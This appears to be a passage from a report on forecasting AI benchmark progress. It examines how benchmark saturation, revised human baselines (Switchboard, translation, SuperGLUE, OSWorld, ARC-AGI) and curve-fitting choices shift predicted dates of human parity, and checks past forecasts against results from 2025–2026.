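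Because the sample is small, the logit result for MMLU-Pro is also weak evidence that the pace stayed the same. Its 95% interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, or from a 21% slowdown to a 16% speed-up.

Costa recommends that benchmark developers plan for saturation and revision by running a fixed group of systems, or keeping some of the same questions, whenever they release a new version. Models with public weights would work well because anyone can run them again years later. A wider range of sources would also help. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 came from METR's newer suite, so a fault in those tasks would affect most of the evidence.

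### Why the surviving benchmarks are not a random sample

Developers build new benchmarks because current models have nearly solved the old ones. According to Lee, AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores after the scores levelled off. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, later helped introduce the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on a new benchmark of this kind start low because its designers wanted a test that current models would fail, so the first results are a poor guide to how far AI is from human ability in general.

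Scores can rise very quickly after a benchmark is revised. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and solve problems in them, OpenAI reported 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It then reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released that September. The test setups may have differed, but a trend line through the first two scores would not have supported a confident prediction of near-perfect results two months later.

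Replacing a benchmark can also change the apparent speed of progress in a single skill. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both test whether models can repair and extend real software. The best score on Verified rose by about one percentage point a month in the half-year before OpenAI abandoned it, while the best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month. A forecaster who switched from Verified to Pro would have concluded that progress in coding had accelerated, but much of the difference came from how close the scores on each benchmark were to its floor or ceiling.

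The selection of which benchmarks and scores are reported can bias forecasts either way. Current charts leave out benchmarks that AI solved quickly, so they over-represent skills in which progress has been slow. But companies tend to stop publishing results once scores flatten, so each series contains the fast middle of the curve and little of the slow end. A straight line fitted to such a series will usually reach a high threshold too early.

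Retiring a benchmark can also leave a forecast with no outcome to check it against. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic kept reporting them, and the forecast of 90% can be graded only because of its April result. If Anthropic had followed OpenAI's advice, the last published scores would have been close to 81%, and the forecast would have looked like a clear failure.

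## What happens when the human score itself changes?

A new human score can move the date of parity by months or years even if AI systems stay the same. On Switchboard, a telephone transcription test, Microsoft claimed parity in October 2016 against a human error rate of 5.9%. IBM then measured the human rate at 5.1%, and Microsoft's system reached that rate only in August 2017. In Chinese–English translation, new evaluations in 2018 found that professionals still outperformed a system Microsoft had announced as their equal.

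Human baselines change for three main reasons. Researchers may remeasure and get a different score, either by chance or because they corrected the answer key. They may test a different group of people, such as professionals instead of students. Or they may change the conditions, such as by giving people more time, better pay or more context. Researchers often change several of these at once, so it can be hard to tell which one changed the score. A baseline can also become outdated without anyone changing it, as the superforecasters' 2024 scores did.

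### Speech recognition

The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. For years researchers cited a human rate of about 4% on Switchboard, but that figure came from a "personal communication" with no published data.

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) replaced the existing human score with one they measured. They added the Switchboard test to a batch of recordings that a commercial vendor was transcribing for Microsoft, without telling the transcribers. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9%. Microsoft's system matched that rate, and a revised version of the paper reported 5.8% for the system.

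IBM doubted the human figure and had its own vendor repeat the measurement. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, reported error rates of 6.1%, 5.3% and 5.7% for three transcribers. After a senior colleague checked their work, the rates fell to 5.6%, 5.1% and 5.2%. IBM used the best of these, 5.1%, as the human score. Its system had an error rate of 5.5%, so it had not reached parity by that standard, although it was slightly better than one of the three checked transcribers.

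In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), Stolcke and Droppo, who worked at Microsoft, explained why the two human scores differed. IBM's vendor knew about the experiment, chose transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Its four transcribers listened to the recordings roughly 12 to 18 times in total. Microsoft had wanted to measure how well professionals did in ordinary work. Stolcke and Droppo noted that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would probably do better still. No single human error rate is correct, so a forecaster has to choose how much human effort the threshold should represent.

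The trend at the time gives the size of the shift in months. The best error rate was 8.0% in May 2015, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), and 5.9% in October 2016. That is a fall of 0.124 points a month, so lowering the human rate by 0.8 points would delay parity by

0.8 / 0.124 = 6.5 months

The actual delay was ten months. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1%, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's speech recognition systems achieve parity with humans* (2017) covered the second claim of parity on 21 August. Progress had slowed as the error rate fell. A curve that assumed the same percentage fall each month would have predicted a delay of about eight months, which is closer than the straight line's prediction.

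Other published estimates of human error would move the date much further.

| Human error rate | Source of the figure | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | Disagreement between quick transcripts of similar calls | By May 2015 |
| 5.9% | Ordinary commercial work, measured by Microsoft | October 2016 |
| 5.1% | Best of three checked transcribers, measured by IBM | August 2017 |
| 4% | Unpublished estimate | Not by June 2022, when the record was 4.3% |

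The highest and lowest of these thresholds give parity dates more than seven years apart. Few people would choose 9.6%, but before 2016 a forecaster would reasonably have used 4%, and AI missed that threshold for years after Microsoft announced parity.

The remeasurement had an even larger effect on CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft had measured error rates of 11.3% for humans and 11.0% for its system, and claimed parity there too. IBM measured 6.8% for its best transcriber and 10.3% for its system, which turned a claimed machine lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 3.5. IBM's transcribers left out far fewer words than Microsoft's, possibly because they could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's received short, separate clips.

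### Errors in the reference transcripts

The reference transcripts also contained mistakes, which raised the measured error rates of people and machines. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to correct them. Most of the corrections restored contractions, because a script had expanded every one, turning "I'm" into "I am". Using the corrected transcripts lowered the measured error rates of six speech recognition systems by 1.7 to 2.4 points, at least twice the 0.8-point difference between the Microsoft and IBM baselines.

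With further changes to the scoring, the best research system's error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. The two best commercial human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% under the new rules, so the system clearly beat them. This doesn't settle whether it beat IBM's transcribers, whose 5.1% error rate would probably also have fallen with a corrected key.

Faria and colleagues' results also show how much the human score depends on what people are paid to do. One company's "verbatim" service cost $2.75 a minute and had an error rate of 4.3%. Its "first draft" service cost $0.79 a minute and had an error rate of 13.0%. The words that the two services did write down were almost equally accurate. The cheaper transcripts mostly left out more words, many of them probably repetitions and fillers that a customer would not miss. (They also lacked speaker labels, so Faria and colleagues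 had to score them slightly differently.)

### Translation

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and rated how accurately its translation conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. The system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores, so this result met their definition.

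Hassan and colleagues' data showed how much the choice of human translation mattered. Besides the translation they had commissioned, they tested one that people had produced by correcting Google Translate's output, which scored 67.3, and the one that came with the original test, which scored 62.1. All three human versions differed significantly from one another. The best system from a 2017 competition scored 62.3, so AI had already reached parity with the weakest human translation that year. Hassan and colleagues had commissioned a better translation because they knew the original one contained errors.

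Two groups then re-evaluated the system using the translations Microsoft had published. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, replaced the crowd workers with professional translators. These raters chose the better of a human translation and Microsoft's, without knowing which was which. They judged some texts as isolated sentences and others as whole news articles. Four raters compared the translations with the Chinese originals for accuracy, and four others judged only how good the English was.

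| What the raters judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The human translation was significantly ahead in every row except the first, which is the closest to Microsoft's design. For accuracy, then, changing the raters did not overturn the result, but showing them whole articles did. The system translated each sentence separately, and some of its errors could not be seen in a single sentence. In one article it gave the same app three different names, including "Twitter Move Car" and "WeChat Move".

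Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined another weakness of the test, in which half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations. The raters read the sentences in order and could see the ones before and after each. The scores below are calculated from the rankings, much as chess ratings are from games.

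| Original language and raters | Human translation | Microsoft's system | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all raters | 0.772 | 1.059 | No |
| Chinese, all raters | 1.939 | 1.199 | Yes |
| Chinese, professional translators | 2.247 | 1.197 | Yes |
| Chinese, researchers | 1.324 | 0.940 | No |

The professionals saw a much larger gap between human and machine translation than the researchers did, and agreed with each other more often. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's original ratings and found that the choice of texts alone had been enough to produce apparent parity. When they kept only the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher, even though the raters were still crowd workers who saw no context.

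Both re-evaluations used few raters, one kind of text and one language pair, but a larger test with other languages gave similar results. In 2018 the organisers of WMT, an annual translation competition, found that an English–Czech system significantly outperformed the human translation, though they warned against calling this parity. In 2019 they used only texts originally written in English and showed raters the surrounding document. The human translation was then significantly better than the same system, as Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) noted in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. Anyone who had recorded 2018 as the year the system passed the human score would have had to withdraw that date in 2019.

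The 2020 study also tested a second professional translation of the Chinese articles, from a different agency that had edited heavily for fluency and dropped some of the content. When judging accuracy, raters strongly preferred the first human translation to the machine's, but did not significantly prefer the second. A forecaster could therefore have found parity in accuracy, or failed to, depending on which agency supplied the baseline.

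These gaps can't be converted into months. Hassan and colleagues warned that raters' scores depend on which other translations they see, so scores from different evaluations can't be compared or used to calculate a rate of improvement. Translated's trend in editing time does give a rate, but it uses a different threshold.

### Language-understanding tests

The SuperGLUE suite of language tests had a single human score, 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed it with 90.3, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). That half-point lead depended on human scores that several teams had collected in different ways.

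Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where those scores came from. On most of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions the machines answered, and on six tasks that sample was 100 questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, those 100 were 3% of the test. People scored 89% on them, with a 95% interval of about six points either way. The five leading systems scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, so the BoolQ results did not establish that any of them was better than people.

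The teams also combined people's answers differently. On most tasks they took a majority vote, often among five people, but on a task about word meanings they averaged individual scores and got 80%. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain would be smaller, but voting could still have raised the human score by several points.

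Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Declerck and colleagues suggested that low pay might explain part of the machines' lead on the $3.60 task. They did not run an experiment to test this, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

The human score on SQuAD, a reading test in which people mark the answer in a passage, was probably too low. For the first version, researchers collected at least three answers to each question, treated one person's answer as the human attempt and used the others as the answer key. If two people marked slightly different phrases, the human attempt could count as wrong even though both understood the passage. Machines trained on thousands of examples could learn which phrases annotators usually marked. The best system eventually beat the human score by 8.3 points on exact matches, but some of that lead may come from copying annotators'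 habits.

These problems also affect trend lines that use human scores indirectly. Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3, for example, set the maximum score on some benchmarks about 5% above the human figure. If the human figure was too low, the curve would flatten too early.

### OSWorld and ARC-AGI

OSWorld's human score of 72.36% comes from the paper that introduced the benchmark, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The participants were computer-science students who had not seen the tasks before. The score corresponds to 267 successes on the original 369 tasks. With that many tasks, the 95% interval from chance alone is roughly 68% to 77%. AI passed 72.36% in December 2025 but did not pass 77% until April 2026.

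All 369 tasks can be done, so impossible tasks don't explain the failures of the students who scored 72.36%. For *OSWorld-Human* (2025), two graduate students worked out a successful sequence of steps for every task and checked each one on the benchmark's own software. They often started from a solution supplied with the task, so their 100% is not a fair baseline for an AI that has to find the solution itself. But their result does mean that the 72.36% reflects how well a particular group did at first sight, and people who knew the software well would probably have scored higher.

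Forecasters can't use the human score from the original *OSWorld* for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours instead of about two minutes.

ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids, has several human scores. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson et al., 2021) found an average of 83.8% on 40 of the easier puzzles. *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) tested 1,729 people on a much larger selection and found averages of 76.2% on the easier public set and 64.2% on the harder one. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported that two people scored 97% and 98% on a private set.

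OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on another set of puzzles in December 2024. That was above the average person's score on the harder public puzzles and far below the scores of the two strong solvers. Both comparisons are approximate because the puzzles were different.

For ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize published an average human score of about 60% and a human panel score of 100%. The panel score means that each puzzle was solved by at least two people, not that any one person solved them all. A forecaster who used 100% as the threshold for human parity would be requiring one AI system to match the combined successes of hundreds of people.

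### What a sound baseline requires

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Researchers should decide which population the baseline represents, recruit enough people from it, and give people and AI the same questions under conditions as similar as possible. They should also report the uncertainty in the human score.

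*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, has similar requirements. AI companies should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the company recruited them and what resources they could use. They should describe any differences between the human and AI tests and justify summarizing the two sets of scores differently, such as by comparing the best human score with the average AI score. When a human comparison is not feasible, they should explain why.

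By these standards, the two Switchboard measurements were fairly good. Both teams described their procedures in enough detail for others to see why the results differed. But IBM compared its system with the best of three transcribers, whom it chose after scoring all three, and neither team used enough transcribers to estimate how much accuracy varies among professionals.

Testing people and machines under identical conditions is not always the fairest choice. Microsoft gave its transcribers the same short clips as its system, which took away context people normally use. In translation, judging isolated sentences hid an advantage human translators have. If the forecast is about replacing professionals, the baseline should come from people working as they normally would, even if that makes the two tests less alike.

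### Converting a baseline error into a date error

A forecaster can estimate how much an error in the human score matters with a simple rule:

date error = baseline error / slope at the crossing

The slope is how fast the AI score is changing when it reaches the human score. The table applies the rule to three benchmarks. The OSWorld figure is half the width of the 95% interval, and the MMLU figure is an assumed one-point error in the expert score.

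| Benchmark | Change or error in the human score | AI progress per year | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 0.8 points | 1.5 points | 6 to 7 months |
| OSWorld | 4.6 points | 48 points | About 1 month |
| MMLU | 1 point | 1.7 points | About 7 months |

OSWorld had by far the largest error in its human score but the smallest shift in its crossing date, because AI was improving so quickly. The rule still underestimated that shift, because the average slope over the past year is only a rough guide to the slope at the crossing. The top score hardly moved between December 2025 and February 2026, so raising the threshold to 77% would have delayed the crossing by about four months.

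On a logit line with slope k, the score rises at a rate of k·H·(1 − H) when it reaches a human baseline of H. In the invented example used earlier, k is 0.606 a year, so a one-point error in the baseline shifts the predicted parity date by less than a month if the baseline is 50%, but by about four months if it is 95%. People score near the top of many benchmarks, where the curve is flattest and small errors in the baseline shift the date most.

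The rule is exact for a straight line but approximate for a curve, because a curve's slope changes. For a large error, calculating the date at both ends of the plausible range of human scores is safer. If the human score in the invented example could be anywhere from 90% to 95%, the logit line reaches parity after 3.3 to 4.5 years. That range of about 15 months doesn't include any uncertainty about AI progress.

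## Which ways of fitting the curve predicted best?

In the one backtest that compared six methods, the most accurate method predicted a general measure of ability from the release date and then converted it into a benchmark score. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to scores over time. Trends based on recent years also predicted better than trends based on the whole record. No curve shape was best in every case, and a close fit to past data was a poor guide to later results. In February 2026, an S-curve fitted METR's time horizons far more closely than an exponential did, but it implied a ceiling of about five hours, and the best models had reached about 40 hours by November.

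### One step or two

Pimpale and colleagues ran this backtest before making their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in MATH, and split the models by release date into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. They counted only errors on frontier models.

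Each method used release date or training compute to predict a benchmark score, either directly or through a general measure of ability. That measure was either the Chatbot Arena rating or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. The researchers calculated PC-1 without the benchmark they were trying to predict.

The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more than small ones.

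| Intermediate measure | Predicted from release date | Predicted from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using release date and PC-1 produced about a third less error than using release date alone. On a benchmark that gains 15 points a year, that is an error of about 6.5 months instead of 10. Pimpale and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings for their published forecasts because nearly all frontier models had one, which added about a month of error by the same conversion.

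Using two steps probably helps because a general measure averages out the quirks of individual benchmarks. The second step can also use every model with a score, since weaker models should follow the same relation between ability and score as stronger ones.

The ranking is still uncertain because there were few frontier models to predict, some test periods lasted only two months, and nearly all the data came from before reasoning models. The method's forecast dates were a month off on SWE-bench Verified but about ten months or more too late on the other two benchmarks, partly because better elicitation raised scores in a way the backtest could not measure.

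### Release date or computing power

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-step comparisons and slightly worse in the one-step comparison. But when Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, including weaker ones, the error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using release date. Companies often release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and compute helps to tell these apart, while release date does not. This matters much less among frontier models, and release date also reflects better algorithms and training data.

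*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that frontier models gained 0.55 units of ability a year on its scale, and that better algorithms would have produced about 0.3 of those units without any increase in training compute. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, but a forecaster who considers only the growth of compute could miss about half of a year's progress. Companies have also stopped publishing the training compute of most frontier models, so forecasts based on it must rely on outside estimates.

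Earlier research relied more on compute. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, found that compute could predict the combined score but not scores on individual tasks. Owen also found forecasting especially hard before scores reached the steep part of the S-curve. Both findings fit how the earlier forecasts for language models turned out. Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3, which averaged many benchmarks, held up well. The forecast that extrapolated MATH scores from model size failed badly, and it relied on a single benchmark with scores below 7%.

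In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found one reason why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from compute: turning a model's raw output into a score weakens its relation with compute. They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability rose steadily with compute, and the correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers considered only the answer options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the relation further.

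The wrong options cause the problem. Suppose extra training raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20% and that of one wrong answer from 5% to 25%. The model now chooses the wrong answer, even though it has become better at predicting the correct one. A forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, which helps explain why combined scores are easier to forecast.

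### How the capability index works

Epoch AI's capability index extends the two-step approach to dozens of benchmarks. The *Rosetta Stone* paper models the score of a system with ability C on a benchmark with difficulty D as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a system one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a system one unit below it scores 12%.

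The researchers estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the 1,324 real scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Even if an old model and a new one share no benchmark, the researchers can compare them through other models that share benchmarks with each. The scale is arbitrary, so they set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They did not use release dates, so they found the straight line that ability follows over time rather than assuming it.

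An S-curve and a clipped straight line fitted almost equally well. With the clipped line, the score rises in proportion to ability until it reaches 100% and then stays there. The mean squared errors were 0.0098 for the S-curve and 0.0095 for the clipped line, which correspond to typical errors of 9.9 and 9.7 percentage points.

The choice matters much more for parity dates, because the two curves differ most near the top. Suppose both pass through 50% today, rising at the same rate, and the S-curve is the logit line from the earlier invented example, with a slope of 0.606 logits a year. The S-curve reaches 90% after 3.6 years and the clipped line after 2.6. They reach a human baseline of 95% after 4.9 and 3.0 years, respectively. Two curves that perform almost equally well on existing scores can therefore give dates nearly two years apart for a high threshold.

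The index estimated time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. The researchers fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested, then checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, explained 75%, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models. Because the split was random, the test measured how well the index estimates missing results, not how well it predicts later ones.

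*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a similar method to forecast Claude Mythos's horizon before METR had tested the model. Donahue fitted a line through 14 reasoning models and predicted 16 hours. METR then warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so we cannot tell from the result whether the forecast was accurate or much too low.

### Did the index forecast hold?

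The *Rosetta Stone* forecast extended the rise of 0.55 units a year to October 2028, predicting that frontier ability would by then reach about 4.4 units. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale. That scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. The paper gave those models 1.81 and 2.65 units, so one unit equals about 23.8 index points. The forecast rise is therefore 13.1 points a year, with a 95% interval of 10.7 to 16.0.

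The paper also reported a slower rise of 0.42 units a year, or 10.0 points, when it included the sparse data from before 2023. The table extends both rates from GPT-5's score in August 2025. It also adds a line that rises 14.0 points a year, based only on the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5. Nobody published this last line as a forecast in 2025, so it benefits from hindsight.

| Data behind the trend | Points a year | Predicted for 9 June 2026 | Predicted for 9 November 2026 |
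|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 10.0 | 158.4 | 162.6 |
| Models since 2023 | 13.1 | 161.0 | 166.5 |
| Reasoning models only | 14.0 | 161.8 | 167.7 |
| Actual record | – | 162.5 | 174 |

In June the main forecast was 1.5 points too low, well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which held the record then, a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. By November the forecast was 7.5 points too low, or about seven months behind. Even the top of the interval for the yearly rise would have given only about 170. The November record is Claude Fable 5.2's score, as reported in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

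These comparisons are slightly imprecise because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. That could account for the error in June but probably not for the one in November. The forecast for 2028 can't be checked yet, though AI will reach the predicted level of about 192 points early unless progress slows.

The paper's conversion from ability to time horizon seems to have done better, but partly by luck. It implies that the horizon multiplies by 7.6 each year, or doubles about every four months. The conversion gives 39 hours for early November 2026 when applied to the main trend line, very close to the roughly 40 hours that METR reported, but more than 120 hours when applied to the actual record of 174. It appears that the index forecast was too low, the conversion gave too long a horizon, and the two errors partly cancelled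 out, although METR's figure may not include the model that set that record.

### How much past data to use

In March 2025 and again in January 2026, METR published doubling times for AI time horizons over several data windows, which allows a direct comparison of short and long windows. The table uses each doubling time to forecast the time horizon in November 2026. The 2025 forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, and the 2026 forecasts from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon.

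| Published | Models used | Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Compared with about 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 8 hours | 5 times too short |
| March 2025 | 2024 only | 143 days | 22 hours | 1.9 times too short |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 197 days | 19 hours | 2.1 times too short |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours | 1.1 times too short |
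| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 89 hours | 2.2 times too long |

The trend fitted to the longest window underestimated progress both times. In March 2025 the one-year window gave a much better forecast. In January 2026, however, the shortest window overshot by about as much as the longest fell short, and the window of about three years was nearly right. That close match may be partly a coincidence, because METR's November figure comes from a newer set of tasks.

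A backtest of the index gave a similar result. According to the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a straight line fitted to frontier abilities up to September 2024 slightly underestimated abilities over the following year, and a line that also included the years before 2023 underestimated them by more. The cut-off was deliberately set at the worst-case point, just as the first reasoning models were arriving.

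Shortening the window whenever progress seems to speed up can mean reacting to false alarms. *Rosetta Stone* tested its method for detecting accelerations on artificial data. With a realistic amount of noise, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but in data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it placed a change in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This was an acceleration of 1.95 times, just under the paper's detection threshold of 2.

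### Frontier scores or all models

A parity date depends on the best available system, but a trend through all models tracks typical releases. In Epoch AI's index, the 12 models released in July 2026 averaged 154.7 points, about 8 below the record at the time. If scores rise 14 points a year, a line through typical releases would put parity nearly seven months later than a line through the records.

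No published backtest changes only whether the curve is fitted to frontier models or to all models. Pimpale and colleagues used frontier models to estimate how ability grows over time and all models to estimate how ability converts into a score. That makes sense, because weaker models' scores help in estimating a benchmark's difficulty but not much in estimating how fast the frontier is moving.

A frontier series is biased toward lucky results because it includes a new model only if that model beats every earlier score. Epoch AI repeated its comparison of curve shapes with other selections of models and reached the same main conclusions.

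### Which curve shape predicted later data

Epoch AI's comparison, published in April 2026, is the broadest test of curve shapes on later data. Epoch fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to four measures of progress. These were its capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the error on later results, then added one more observation and repeated. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

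On the first three measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was about two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not emphasised in recent training, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

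Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so the test could not determine how fast progress was growing. The two-line fit also benefited from hindsight. In September 2024 nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because the first ones had only just appeared. An analyst would have had to decide that they were different enough to need a new trend line.

Later results suggest that even the curve shape that predicted best underestimated the pace of progress. When Epoch AI published the comparison, the highest index score was 158.6, from GPT-5.4 Pro. If the record had risen 14 points a year from that model's release, it would have reached about 168 by early November, about six points below the actual score.

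*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also from April 2026, compared curve shapes only on the data used to fit them. It fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (an S-curve that slows down more gradually than it speeds up) to frontier scores on five benchmarks. It ranked them by AIC, a measure that combines a curve's error with a penalty for each parameter, with lower values being better.

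| Benchmark | Frontier scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

Only two of these results are clear. The straight line predicted best by a wide margin on MATH, and both S-curves did much better than it on GPQA Diamond. On the other benchmarks, the best and worst curves are less than three points apart, which is weak evidence for any of them. The Gompertz curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, an impossible score.

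The samples are too small for ordinary AIC. With n observations and k parameters, statisticians usually add a correction of

2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

For the seven MMLU scores, the correction adds 20 points to a curve with four parameters but only 3 to a straight line with two. With the correction, the straight line would win on four of the five benchmarks. The result for GPQA Diamond would depend on whether one also counts the size of the random error as a parameter. Seven to ten scores therefore cannot determine how a curve will bend. A straight line still would not be a sensible forecast, since it would soon pass 100%.

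### The S-curve that predicted a plateau

The same problem led to a more prominent dispute over METR's time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argued that the data supported a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. It fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had concluded that any inflection point was far in the future.

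On the data used for fitting, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison was unfair, as the researchers acknowledged. Their S-curve had three parameters instead of two, and they had fitted it to horizons in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. An error of 10% adds 144 to the total for a two-hour horizon but only 1 for a ten-minute horizon.

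The published figures imply that the S-curve's ceiling is below about 5.2 hours. The curve's average squared error over 15 models is 27, so it cannot have missed any of them by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5, released two months after the inflection point, had a horizon of 137 minutes, so the curve was below about 157 minutes at the inflection point. An S-curve of this type is at half its maximum there, so the ceiling is less than twice that.

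Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and came close to that ceiling, with a horizon of about 4.8 hours on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and the best models reached about 40 hours in November. METR's newer tasks gave somewhat longer horizons for the same models (55% longer for GPT-5), but raising the ceiling by 55% brings it only to about 8 hours.

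The paper's more elaborate model treated progress as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The inflection point was November 2024 for the language model and June 2026 for reasoning. The paper's reasoning was that a new technology can prolong apparently exponential growth after an older one slows, but that growth stops without another breakthrough. The projections were close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's original seven-month trend gives only 8 hours for November, so the projections, which flattened below that trend, were too low by a factor of at least five.

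The researchers presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and called for later data to decide between the curves. So far, that data has fit neither S-curve. Growth may still slow eventually, but the 2025 data were not enough to predict when.

### Assumptions inside the time horizon

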